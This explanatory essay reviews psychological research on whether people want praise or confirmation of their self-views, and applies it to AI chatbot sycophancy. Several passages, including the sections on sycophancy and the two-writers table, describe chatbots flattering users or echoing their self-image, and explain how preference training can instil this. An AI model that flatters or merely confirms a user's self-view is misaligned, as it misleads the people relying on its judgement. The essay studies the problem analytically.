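# Do people want AI to flatter them or to confirm their self-image?

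## Wanting praise and wanting to be seen as one sees oneself

Psychologists use two motives, self-enhancement and self-verification, to explain why people welcome some judgements of themselves and resist others. Self-enhancement is the motive to think well of oneself and to have other people do the same. Self-verification is the motive to have other people confirm what one already believes about oneself, including the unflattering parts. Calling someone clever satisfies both motives if they already think they are clever, so their pleasure doesn't show which one they wanted satisfied. The motives conflict in someone who thinks they are stupid, because praise for their intelligence contradicts their self-image and confirming that self-image means insulting them.

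Social psychologists have argued for decades about whether people more strongly want praise or want others to see them as they see themselves. This now matters for AI chatbots, because people ask chatbots for opinions on their essays, quarrels and characters, and because developers train chatbots partly on which replies people like. A common complaint is that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which may or may not be praise, depending on the user.

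### Self-views and the motives attached to them

A self-view is a belief about oneself, such as "I am a poor writer" or "I am good with children". It can be positive or negative, and held with more or less certainty. In *Eighty phenomena about the self*, Thagard and Wood (2015) note that psychologists now describe people as having self-views in many domains rather than one unified self-concept. They also distinguish the content of these beliefs from self-esteem, which is a person's evaluation of themselves as good or bad, worthy or unworthy.

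The two desires can differ widely. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, asked 486 undergraduates to rate themselves against other students on intellect, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill. At least one strength was named by 80% of students with very low self-esteem, and at least one weakness by 65% of those with very high self-esteem. The five ratings correlated only modestly with one another, at about 0.2. Negative self-views are therefore not limited to a special type of person, since most people have one about something. For example, someone who is proud of their cooking may be ashamed of their writing.

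Self-enhancement is the older of the two ideas. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, trace it to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who asserted in 1937 that people have a vital need to view themselves positively. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, went much further, arguing that an unrealistically good opinion of oneself is normal in healthy people and may even help them to be happy and productive. Part of their evidence was that people rate themselves above the average person on a wide range of traits and abilities, including driving. This evidence is a little weak, since most drivers can be better than an average lowered by a few terrible ones. Taylor and Brown also cite a finding without this weakness, in which observers watched students in a group task and rated them as less friendly, warm and assertive than the students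 rated themselves. They add, more tentatively, that people with low self-esteem or moderate depression rate themselves closer to how observers rate them.

Some psychologists count only exaggeration as self-enhancement. Alicke and Sedikides (2011), in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection*, define it as a tendency to claim more standing or credit "than is objectively warranted". It is clearer to use the term only for the desire for praise, because people can want praise that they deserve. An evaluation more favourable than the evidence supports can then be called flattery.

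On the simple version of the theory, everybody wants praise equally. On the compensatory version, people with negative self-views want it more because they rarely get it. Swann and his co-authors reviewed the literature in 1989 and found good support for the simple version and little for the compensatory one.

Self-verification goes back to Prescott Lecky, a psychologist whose main work appeared in 1945. According to Epstein (1973), Lecky placed the self-concept at the centre of the personality and recognised only one major motive, a striving for unity. In Lecky's view, people accept ideas that fit the whole and reject or alter those that do not. The American writer Spencer Heath recorded an example in pencil notes from about 1934, apparently taken from a lecture or book of Lecky's. A boy who had decided that he was a poor speller was being "true to himself" when he misspelled words. Heath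 also noted that this idea clashed with the boy's other values, or he would have misspelled every word.

William Swann, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, turned this line of thought into self-verification theory in 1983. He traces the desire to have even a low opinion of oneself confirmed back to childhood. Children notice how other people treat them and draw conclusions about what they are like. As evidence accumulates, they grow more certain of these conclusions and use them to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to behave. By adulthood, many other expectations depend on a firmly held self-view, so a remark that contradicts it puts those expectations in doubt as well.

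Swann and colleagues describe two kinds of benefit from having one's self-image confirmed. The epistemic benefit is confidence that one knows oneself and can handle social life. The pragmatic benefit is smoother dealings with other people, who will patronise a person they underrate and expect too much of a person they overrate. For example, a manager who wrongly believes a clerk is good with figures may give that clerk the accounts to keep.

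Ashokkumar and Swann's *The Saboteur Within* supports the epistemic half with a case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks. His patient William Thompson had lost so much of his memory that he forgot who he was and no longer knew how to act towards other people. The case makes it plausible that people need some view of themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they need to keep a wrong one. The theory relies on a further claim for that, which is that giving up a settled self-view is unsettling even when the new one is more positive.

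According to Swann, everyone wants both praise and to be seen as they see themselves, and people with negative self-views who seek out criticism feel just as bad on receiving it as anyone else does. Finding a compliment wrong takes more thought than enjoying it, because a person must not only recognise it as a compliment but also compare it with what they believe about themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann infer that praise may please someone with a negative self-view at first and trouble them a moment later.

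A third motive, self-assessment, is the wish to learn the truth about oneself, whether or not it is pleasant or familiar. The psychologist Yaacov Trope developed the idea by studying which tasks people choose. In *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, Trope and Brickman (1975) treated a task as informative, or diagnostic, to the extent that able and less able people perform differently on it. People who mainly want information about themselves should pick the most diagnostic task, even if it is very easy or very hard. In *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice*, Strube and Roemmele distinguish this view, on which people seek accurate information whatever it does to their self-esteem, from the self-enhancement view, on which they want accurate information only if it is also favorable.

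Self-assessment is harder to tell from self-verification, because "you write badly" sounds true to a person convinced that they write badly. Asking them whether they want honesty will not help, because they will say yes under either motive. A better test is how certain they already are about what they ask. Someone who wants to learn should ask about the things they are unsure of, whereas Swann and colleagues point to evidence that people seek confirmation most for the self-views they are most certain of.

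### Why a liking for praise settles so little

Most people think well of themselves in most respects. In the questionnaire study above, even students in the lowest tenth for self-esteem rated themselves above average on most of the five attributes. So if an experimenter offers an ordinary group of people a choice between praise and criticism, and most choose the praise, the result fits both theories, because the praise was pleasant and also matched what they already believed. Repeating the study with many more people of the same kind would not show which theory is right.

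The theories make different predictions about people with negative self-views. These people should prefer favourable evaluations, like everyone else, if self-enhancement is the stronger motive, and unfavourable ones if self-verification is stronger. Kwang and Swann call a study a critical test if it can detect this difference. Such a study must measure participants' self-views and include some people whose self-views are negative.

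An evaluation can confirm a self-view only if both concern the same thing. Telling a woman with low self-esteem that she is bad at tennis confirms nothing unless she thinks she is bad at tennis. Self-verification also requires the evaluation to match the self-view, so praise can be too positive, as when someone who considers themselves fairly good at their job is told they are a genius at it. Researchers can therefore also learn about the two motives from people with moderately positive self-views, provided the praise is extravagant enough.

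### Sycophancy and how models come by it

In ordinary English, a sycophant is a person who flatters the powerful for gain. Nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention insincerity, self-interest or the importance of the person flattered. AI researchers have dropped most of these elements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, define sycophancy as the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. They use a narrower term, social sycophancy, for affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image, as distinct from agreeing with factual claims such as "Nice is the capital of France".

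Studies have measured sycophancy in several ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false statements, support for a user's side in a personal conflict, support for their politics, and failure to question how they framed a problem. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) argue that praise should be treated separately, because a model can praise a user lavishly while disagreeing with them, or agree without praising them.

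In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that they did not and that their actions make sense. The researchers count this reply as sycophantic, although it contradicts the user, because it is what the user implicitly wants to hear. This will often be right, but it assumes that the user wants praise more than confirmation. If the user has a settled belief that they always behave badly, Swann's theory implies that the sycophantic reply would be "yes, that sounds like you".

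A leading explanation of sycophancy is preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that people prefer. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that the question "which response is better?" compresses everything a rater cares about into one choice, and that raters can easily mistake agreement with the user for quality. If they tend to do so, the reward model can learn to favour agreement and pass that preference on to the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the earlier evidence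 for this causal chain as observational.

A comparison of this kind records which reply a person chose, but not what they think of themselves unless the developer also asks. Without that information, a choice of the warmer reply is as ambiguous as a student's choice of praise in the laboratory, because the person may want praise or may want a reply that matches their self-image.

### Two writers and one short story

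Suppose two writers of the same age and experience each show a chatbot the same short story. The story is competent, with believable dialogue and clear scenes, but the ending comes too quickly. One writer thinks they are bad at writing fiction, and the other thinks they are brilliant at it.

An AI's evaluation of a user can be compared with what the user believes about themselves and with what the evidence supports. Researchers have tended to compare different pairs of these three. Taylor and Brown compare belief with evidence, and call a self-view more favorable than the evidence supports an illusion. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare the AI's reply with the evidence. They ask how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the ability expected of that user, so a child who adds five and five earns praise that would be absurd for a mathematics professor. Swann compares the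 reply with the belief. A reply is flattering if it is more favorable than the evidence supports, and self-confirming if it follows the user's self-view regardless of the evidence. Telling the two apart takes more than one of these comparisons.

The table gives four replies that a chatbot might produce for each writer.

| Kind of reply | To the writer who thinks they are bad at it | To the writer who thinks they are brilliant |
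|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "This is brilliant. You have a rare gift." | "This is brilliant. You have a rare gift." |
| Self-confirming | "You're right, this is poor. Fiction isn't your strength." | "You're right, this is brilliant. You have a rare gift." |
| Accurate | "This is a competent story. The dialogue works, but the ending is rushed." | "This is a competent story. The dialogue works, but the ending is rushed." |
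| Purely acknowledging | "I see that you think of yourself as a bad writer." | "I see that you think of yourself as a brilliant writer." |

In the confident writer's column, the flattering and self-confirming replies contain the same judgement, so a researcher who saw only that column could not tell which kind the chatbot was producing or which kind the writer enjoyed. In the doubting writer's column, the two replies contain opposite judgements. The self-confirming one is harsher than the story deserves, so a researcher looking for excessive praise would miss it, even though the chatbot has deferred to the doubting writer as completely as to the confident one.

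The accurate reply to both writers is "competent," which the confident writer hears as a lower rating than their own and the doubting writer hears as praise. That praise isn't flattery, because it is accurate even though it is well above what the doubting writer believes of themselves. A doubting writer who bristles at a compliment may therefore be rejecting the truth rather than flattery. One way to find out would be to offer them "competent" and "brilliant" separately and see whether they resist both.

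For a third writer, who believes they are competent, the accurate and self-confirming replies would be the same, and only the flattering reply would differ. A self-confirming reply can therefore be true. Its fault, if it has one, is that it would have matched the writer's belief even if the story had been dreadful.

The evidence is the least exact of the three reference points. Experienced readers will differ over a story, which has no single right answer as a sum does, so "competent" stands for the range in which most of them would place it. A single story is also better evidence of its own quality than of its author's ability. A reader can judge "the dialogue works" from the pages alone, but "you have a rare gift" is a claim about a person, which one story could hardly support even if it were excellent. Vennemeyer and colleagues score praise for the person, the process and the outcome separately,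 which makes it possible to catch a reply that is fair to the work but overpraises its author.

The acknowledging reply doesn't fall on the scale from bad to brilliant because it contains no evaluation. It shows that the chatbot has registered the user's self-view but leaves open whether that view is right. However, Cheng and colleagues observe that a seemingly neutral reply can implicitly affirm a user's framing by leaving it unchallenged, and a writer who has just called themselves hopeless may well hear "I see that you think so" as polite agreement.

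## Experiments that set the two motives against each other

Suppose that, in a critical test, people who think they are good company rate a compliment saying so four points above a criticism saying they are dull. If people who think they are dull also rate the compliment four points higher, their self-view has made no difference, and self-enhancement alone can explain the result. If they rate the criticism four points higher, self-verification alone can explain it. Most real results fall between these two.

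Kwang and Swann score such results with two standard statistics. They count the main effect, which is the preference for praise averaged over both groups, as evidence for self-enhancement. They count the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' preferences, as evidence for self-verification.

An interaction can take two forms. In a crossover, people with negative self-views prefer criticism. In attenuation, they still prefer praise, but less strongly than people with positive self-views do. The standard test counts both as self-verification. Kwang and Swann defend this by arguing that the theory is about how well an evaluation matches a self-view, not only whether it is good or bad. They cite a study in which even people with positive self-views felt less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely favourably. But the difference matters for deciding how a chatbot should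 reply, because under attenuation both groups still prefer praise.

Comparing the two statistics shows which of these has happened. With two groups of equal size, the main effect is half the sum of their preferences for praise, counting a preference for criticism as negative. The interaction, put on the same scale, is half the difference. If one group prefers praise by 4 points and the other prefers criticism by 1, the main effect is 1.5 and the interaction is 2.5. If the second group instead prefers praise by 2 points, the main effect is 3 and the interaction is 1. The interaction is larger only when the second group prefers criticism. So when researchers report that verification was stronger than enhancement, they are in effect reporting a crossover.

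Neither statistic isolates its motive completely. A main effect can reflect self-verification among the majority who think well of themselves, which Kwang and Swann put at roughly 70% of an ordinary sample. Recruiting equal numbers from the top and bottom of a self-esteem scale solves this only if the people at the bottom really think badly of themselves. The interaction can appear even without a wish to be criticised, because someone who thinks they are dull may suspect that a compliment is mistaken or insincere.

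### Thoughts and feelings about the same comment

Early tests gave contradictory results. In 1975 the psychologist J. S. Shrauger reviewed them and suggested that the outcome depended on what researchers measured. People's thoughts about feedback seemed to depend on whether it matched their self-views, while their feelings seemed to depend on whether it was positive. But each study had measured either thoughts or feelings, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern.

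Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, measured both motives in the same people. They gave a large group of students a questionnaire about social confidence and recruited 106 whose scores fell in the top or bottom fifth. Each student read aloud from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape*, believing that an evaluator was watching through a soundproof one-way mirror. The experimenter then brought a handwritten note, prepared in advance, that described the student either as socially confident and at ease with strangers or as rather anxious and doubtful of their social competence. Afterward, the students answered questions about the note, their mood and the evaluator.

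| Average rating (higher is more favourable) | Confident students: praise | Confident students: criticism | Unconfident students: praise | Unconfident students: criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the note (5 to 45) | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Mood (0 to 89) | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

Confident students thought the favourable note was far more accurate, while unconfident students thought the unfavourable one was more accurate. But both groups felt worse after criticism, and the difference between their reactions was not statistically reliable. Both groups also preferred the evaluator who had praised them, though the preference was about half as large among unconfident students.

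The effect on mood also faded quickly. When students reported their mood first, their scores after praise and after criticism differed by about 15 points. When they answered the questions about accuracy first, the gap was only 5 points. Swann and colleagues could not tell whether thinking about the note had calmed the students or whether a few minutes' delay had been enough.

The unconfident students had a middling opinion of their social skills. They averaged 46 on a questionnaire whose midpoint was 48, while the confident students averaged 70. The unfavourable note was mild, so it may have fitted that opinion well. It may even have been partly true, since two observers who watched the speeches rated the unconfident students as less sociable and self-confident than the others. An unconfident student who called the note accurate could have been confirming a self-view, recognising a fact,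 or both.

Accuracy ratings are therefore weak evidence of a motive. A person who believes they are shy will agree that "you seem shy" is accurate whether or not they wanted to hear it, much as they would agree with a correct statement of their age.

Other researchers have found the same split between thoughts and feelings. Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995), in *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, gave 172 people good or bad results on an anagram test. They predicted that people would feel better after good results but would judge results as more accurate when they matched their view of themselves. The findings generally supported these predictions.

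Self-views do have some effect on how feedback makes people feel, however. In *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships* (2024), people with more negative self-views reported lower moods after positive feedback. Feedback that applied to them also improved their mood less than it improved other people's. So they enjoyed praise less, but having their self-image confirmed did not cheer them up instead. The effect was small, with self-views explaining about 4% more of the variation in mood.

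### Which feedback people ask for

Choosing to hear criticism is better evidence of wanting it than calling it accurate is. In the first of three experiments published in 1989, Swann and colleagues told 43 women at the University of Texas that a computer was analysing their personalities. The women had already rated themselves on the five attributes from the same paper's questionnaire study, which include intellect and sport. While they waited, they ranked the attributes by how much they wanted to hear about each. For each attribute, they then chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three questions invited favourable answers, such as a question about their greatest asset at sports, and three invited unfavourable ones.

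The main analysis covered the 20 women who saw themselves as clearly good at one thing and clearly bad at another. Ten of them most wanted to hear about their best attribute, and only one most wanted to hear about her worst. Women with low self-esteem also preferred to hear about their strengths. But when the 20 women had to ask about their worst attribute, they chose an average of 1.25 unfavourable questions and 0.75 favourable ones. For their best attribute, they chose an average of 0.70 unfavourable questions and 1.30 favourable ones.

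This crossover is fragile. The preference for criticism of the worst attribute narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and it disappeared when Swann and colleagues included all the women. The full group chose equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable questions about their worst attribute, though 29% of them still thought they were good at it. People seem to prefer criticism only when their self-view is distinctly negative, not merely less positive.

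A second experiment replaced the computer with the students' own roommates, because people might ask a machine for criticism but not someone they lived with. The pattern was the same, although the main analysis included only ten people. Students who asked for more favourable feedback had roommates who were keener to keep living with them. Asking for criticism may have put roommates off, or the students who asked for it may have been harder to live with for other reasons.

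In the third experiment, 26 students met in groups of four strangers, introduced themselves and rated one another. Each student then received three invented ratings, supposedly from the other members. One member appeared to have praised the student's best attribute, another to have criticised their worst, and the third to have praised their worst. When asked whom they would like to talk to further, 22 of the 26 students preferred the person who had praised their best attribute to the person who had criticised their worst. Of the two people who had rated their worst attribute, 16 students preferred the one who had criticised it and 10 preferred the one who had praised it.

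The 16 to 10 split is weak evidence, since 26 coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven about a third of the time. The strength of the students' preferences also leaned towards the critic, but not quite significantly (p = 0.069). The praise was also extravagant, with the admirer rating the students' worst attribute as highly as they rated their best. Some students might have rejected an admirer who was so obviously wrong but welcomed a more modest compliment.

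Together, the three experiments suggest that people prefer to talk about their strengths, as self-enhancement predicts. They also suggest that people lean towards criticism when the subject is something they are sure they are bad at, as self-verification predicts. The evidence for the second finding comes from very few people.

### Americans, Indians and Taiwanese

Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013) ran larger tests in *Do people want to be flattered or understood?* Their first experiment recruited 108 Americans and 108 Indians online, who completed the same questionnaire about social confidence as participants in the 1987 study. They then imagined that pairs of acquaintances, potential employers and friends had read their answers, and that one member of each pair had written a moderately favourable description of them and the other a moderately unfavourable one. They rated the accuracy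 of both descriptions on an 11-point scale.

On average, participants gave the favourable descriptions 6.75 and the unfavourable ones 5.88. Self-views made a much bigger difference, and people with negative self-views rated the unfavourable descriptions as more accurate than the favourable ones. This interaction between self-view and favourability was stronger among Americans than Indians, with effect sizes of 0.63 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the Indians leaned towards praise overall.

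The second experiment used 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students from the top and bottom quarters of their own country's scores. These students believed that two other participants had really evaluated them. The evaluations were now numerical. One evaluator's ratings for sociability, likability and being interesting averaged 8.67 on an 11-point scale, and the other's averaged 4.67. Seih and colleagues measured accuracy by asking the students how well they felt each evaluator understood them.

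This time students felt much better understood by the favourable evaluator, who scored 7.02 for understanding, than by the unfavourable one, who scored 3.19. Self-views still mattered, to a similar degree in both countries, but negative self-views only weakened the preference for praise instead of reversing it. If the groups were equal in size, the reported statistics imply that students with positive self-views felt about 5.4 points better understood by the person who praised them, compared with about 2.3 points for students with negative self-views.

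Seih and colleagues suspect that low numbers felt more threatening than mildly critical words. The change of question could matter as much, because people may feel understood by someone who is kind to them even if they find that person's description too generous. The questionnaire also measured only social confidence, whereas the evaluators rated likability and interest as well, and a shy person can believe that they are likable. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. But when a chatbot developer asks users whether they feel understood, praise might raise the score among people who doubt the praise.

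Seih and colleagues warn against treating the higher score for praise as proof of self-enhancement, because students may honestly have thought that the favourable evaluation suited them better. They think it would be better proof if people embraced praise that was more favourable than their self-view by some objective standard.

### Pooling the experiments

Kwang and Swann did a meta-analysis of the critical tests available in 2010, averaging their results and giving larger studies more weight. They searched databases and earlier reviews and asked other researchers for studies they had missed. Each study had to measure self-views and report enough data to calculate the effects of both motives. The table gives these effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship.

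| What the studies measured | Studies | People | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback | 38 | 3,974 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | 4,112 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Seeking feedback | 19 | 1,624 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

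The first two rows support Shrauger's suggestion that people's thoughts about feedback depend on whether it fits their self-view, while their feelings depend on how favorable it is. The third row is the most relevant to what people want, and it shows the two motives to be almost equally strong. By the arithmetic given earlier, this implies that people with negative self-views were on average close to indifferent between praise and criticism. That contradicts the claim that everyone mainly wants praise, but it hardly shows that these people crave criticism.

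Within the third row, the results depended on how researchers asked. When people had to choose which feedback to see, verification led, 0.32 to 0.18. When they rated how much they would like to see each kind, enhancement led, 0.41 to 0.27. Picking one of two chatbot replies is more like the first task, and scoring each reply is more like the second.

The last two rows cover studies of whether people in couples are happier or closer, or stay together longer, when their partner thinks highly of them or when their partner sees them as they see themselves. Kwang and Swann divided these studies by whether a partner's criticism might signal the end of the relationship. They put all dating couples in the high-risk group, along with married couples who had rated each other's lovable qualities or general worth. The division makes sense, but they adopted it after noticing in the feedback-seeking studies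 that people avoided critics who seemed likely to reject them. Two studies of divorce also appear in both rows, with ratings of general worth in one and of specific qualities in the other. The reversal between the rows therefore suggests a promising explanation but doesn't test it independently.

### Problems with the meta-analysis

Swann devised self-verification theory, so the rules for including studies may have favoured it. Some rules followed directly from the theory. For example, Kwang and Swann left out a study that measured people's view of their social skills and then tested them on a spatial task. Other decisions were more debatable, such as dropping an experiment in which people with negative self-views strongly preferred a favourable evaluator, on the grounds that the unfavourable one seemed likely to reject them.

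However, the exclusions did not consistently favour either motive. Among studies of thoughts, they raised the average for verification from 0.25 to 0.30 and slightly lowered the average for enhancement. They raised the average for enhancement from 0.26 to 0.29 among studies of feelings, and from 0.19 to 0.22 among studies of feedback seeking. They left only one of the six studies of people's behaviour towards others. It had 24 participants, and Kwang and Swann rightly drew no conclusion from it.

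Who ran the experiments seems to matter more. Swann was an author of 10 of the 19 studies of feedback seeking. In those 10, the average effect, weighted by sample size, was 0.05 for enhancement and 0.23 for verification. In the other nine, the averages were 0.37 and 0.26. Independent researchers found verification about as strong as Swann's group did, which is good evidence that it is real, but they found far more enhancement.

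Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure. In five of the nine independent studies, people rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback, the method that favours enhancement. In the other four, people had to choose, and the results were 0.24 for enhancement and 0.28 for verification, close to the overall result. Four studies are too few to rule out other differences between the laboratories.

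The significance tests have a more basic fault, which is that they treat each participant as a separate observation of the difference between the motives, when each study supplied only one. For feedback seeking, Kwang and Swann report that verification significantly exceeded enhancement, with a t value of −4.46. A t value compares a difference with its uncertainty, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as significant. Their calculation used 1,624 participants from 19 studies. Repeating it with 19 observations, and their own figures for the average difference and its spread, gives a t value of about −0.5, so the studies don't show that either motive is stronger in feedback seeking. After the same correction, the difference for feelings remains significant, with a t value of about 3, but the difference for thoughts does not, with a t value of only about −1.5.

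Kwang and Swann also report that enhancement was significantly stronger for accuracy ratings, the most common measure of thoughts about feedback. This is odd because verification was stronger for thoughts as a whole. The number of participants in the test shows that it used all 19 studies of accuracy, including the four they said they had excluded. With those four, the averages are 0.27 for enhancement and 0.20 for verification. Without them, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.31 for enhancement and 0.33 for verification.

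One of the remaining entries also looks wrong. Kwang and Swann list the accuracy ratings from the 1987 experiment as 0.30 for enhancement and 0.28 for verification. Converting the statistics that Swann and colleagues originally published gives about 0.41 and 0.67, which clearly favors verification. The same conversion reproduces the listed figure for mood, so the conversion method probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. If this is an error, it weakens the evidence for the theory Swann was defending.

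These problems make the small differences in the table unreliable, especially the one between 0.25 and 0.22, but they don't overturn the broad finding that self-views affect what people think of feedback and which feedback they seek.

### Newer experiments

Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2026) report a much larger study of what people think of unwelcome feedback in *The Ego's Bodyguard*. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data. They tested the social sensitivity of 1,744 German-speaking adults by having them read emotions from photographs of eyes. They then told each person, at random, that they had done better than either 80% or 20% of other people, and asked whether the test was any good.

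People who received the bad result thought less of the test by 0.84 standard deviations, a large main effect in favour of praise. The more socially sensitive people had believed themselves to be, the more valid they found the test after a good result and the less valid after a bad one. General self-esteem had a much weaker effect, which supports the idea that a self-view matters only when the feedback concerns the same quality.

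Heine and colleagues interpret this as people protecting a flattering self-image, but they accept that people with low opinions of themselves may have trusted the bad result because it matched their self-view. Under the standard scoring, the study supports both motives. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, only people whose self-views were about one and a half standard deviations below average would have trusted a bad result as much as a good one. For nearly everyone else, self-views affected how strongly they favoured the good result but did not reverse the preference.

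Wanting the truth did not make people less defensive. Among those who said they most wanted to know their real strengths and weaknesses, opinions of the test depended more on whether the result was good or bad.

The undated preprint *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception* reports a result that neither theory predicts. In its first experiment, Israeli psychology students rated themselves on various traits and, a week later, completed a short questionnaire about each of 16 traits. They then saw invented scores that either matched their own ratings or differed by about 30 points out of 100. After seeing the scores, they could give up part of a small cash bonus to improve their chances of retaking a questionnaire, or of avoiding it. After exclusions, 58 students remained.

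The students paid to retake the questionnaires that contradicted their self-views and to avoid the ones that confirmed them, although the researchers had expected them to value the confirming ones. They paid most to retake those that had scored them too low, giving up about 16% of the available bonus. Yet they rated the confirming scores as far more accurate, with averages of 79 and 90 out of 100, compared with 31 and 46 for the contradictory ones.

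Retaking a questionnaire is an unusual way to seek feedback. A student who gets an insultingly low score may want to try again to correct it, which would be another form of self-verification or self-enhancement. Students who get the score they expected also have little to gain from repeating the questionnaire. But in a later experiment in the same series, people also gave up money to get information that might contradict their self-image from a valid algorithm, which looks more like curiosity. The researchers suggest that people may be more willing to learn something new about themselves when the source isn't human.

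## When each motive prevails, and what critics dispute

Whether people prefer praise or confirmation depends partly on how long they have to think, who is judging them and how sure they are of their self-view. Psychologists have tested these conditions mostly on students, often in small groups. They broadly agree on when people with negative self-views choose criticism but disagree about why. Some critics doubt that anyone wants confirmation for its own sake.

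### Time and attention

If checking a compliment against a self-view takes longer than enjoying it, hurried people should favour praise. Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in 1990 by asking people which of two evaluators they wanted to meet. According to Ashokkumar and Swann, people who had to choose quickly picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves, and those with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one only when they had time to think. Rehearsing a phone number while choosing had the same effect as hurrying. The effect of hurrying may matter for chatbots if people rate replies quickly. Similarly, Beer, Chester and Hughes found in *Social threat and cognitive load magnify self-enhancement and attenuate self-deprecation* that people comparing themselves with others judged their own personalities and futures more favourably when they were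 also doing a demanding mental task, or when something had threatened their self-esteem.

Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, varied the time more finely. In three experiments, students saw two invented sets of ratings of how sociable, likeable and interesting they were. One set averaged 8.33 out of 10. The other averaged 5, close to how students with low social confidence rated themselves. The table shows how strongly these unconfident students favoured the better ratings, or the person who had supposedly given them. A negative number means they favoured the worse ratings or rater.

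| What unconfident students judged | After 10 seconds | After 45 seconds | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with no further instruction | 3.09 | 1.08 | not tested |
| Accuracy, while thinking about what they were like | 2.00 | −1.00 | not tested |
| Accuracy, while thinking about why they were like that | 0.80 | 2.67 | not tested |
| Wish to meet the evaluator | 1.46 | 0.15 | 1.64 |

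Forty-five seconds of thought weakened the preference for praise in three of the four rows, but none of those three results differed reliably from zero. The students became roughly indifferent; they did not start to prefer criticism. Hixon and Swann reply that the absolute size of a preference depends on details such as the wording of the evaluation, so only the differences between conditions test their theory. But each condition had only 9 to 14 students.

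Thinking for longer did not always make people choose confirmation. Students with three minutes to decide whom to meet favoured the admirer again. Hixon and Swann suggest that these students had realised how little accuracy mattered in a 20-minute chat with another student. In a companion study with higher stakes, more time strengthened the preference for the critic, but the effect was unreliable, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

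The kind of thinking also mattered. Students who considered why they were the way they were kept favouring praise, perhaps because they spent the time explaining away their faults. Other researchers have found that this kind of thinking curbs self-enhancement, so the result may not apply to people with more positive self-views.

Hixon and Swann call the effect of reflection "self-insight", meaning access to what people already believe about themselves. In another experiment, 45 women with fairly low opinions of themselves rated five of their attributes, some while remembering an eight-digit number. The undistracted women's pattern of strengths and weaknesses matched a friend's ratings more closely, with an average correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the distracted women. But the undistracted women rated their social skills 0.83 points lower than their friends rated them, while the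 distracted women rated theirs 0.32 points higher. If the friends were right, reflection gave the women a better idea of their relative strengths but made them too hard on themselves.

### Partners, roommates and firm beliefs

Criticism is more threatening from someone who might leave than from someone who will stay. The best-known evidence is a 1994 study of married and dating couples by Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon. Married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them, whereas daters preferred partners who thought highly of them, regardless of their own self-views. Hixon and Swann explain that dating partners are still evaluating each other, so each partner's good opinion may decide whether the relationship survives. A spouse's opinion also carries more weight as evidence, and a mistaken one can disrupt daily life for years.

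However, researchers can't randomly assign people to marry, and married couples differ from dating couples in other ways. They have usually known each other longer, and some couples who were unhappy with how they saw each other have already separated. The comparison fits the idea that fear of rejection suppresses self-verification, but these other differences could also explain the result.

The certainty of a self-view also matters. Swann and Pelham reported in 2002 that students with negative self-views were more committed to living with roommates who also thought poorly of them, but only when the students were certain of those self-views and considered them important. Someone who vaguely suspects that they are boring may therefore be happier to hear otherwise than someone who is sure of it and considers it an important part of who they are.

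The feedback people want also depends on what they can do with it. *Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011) reviews experiments in which people preferred accurate feedback before making a decision and positive feedback afterwards. People also preferred accuracy about traits they could change and praise about traits they could not. For example, a writer may want the truth about a story when deciding whether to submit it, but only congratulations after submitting it.

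### Depression and the choice of sadness

If certainty strengthens the wish for confirmation, depressed people should show that wish clearly, because many hold negative self-views firmly. Giesler, Josephs and Swann tested this in 1996 by offering people a choice between a favourable and an unfavourable assessment of their personality. Most depressed participants chose the unfavourable one, while most cheerful participants chose the favourable one. In related experiments, depressed people preferred meeting a critic to joining an unrelated study, so they were not just choosing the less unpleasant of two meetings.

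These choices do not mean that depressed people want everyone to think badly of them. Gregg (2009) points out in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, a critique of self-verification theory, that they wanted friends and dating partners to see them less positively than cheerful people wanted to be seen, but never negatively. In the 1996 study, their desire to read the favourable assessment was also still fairly high.

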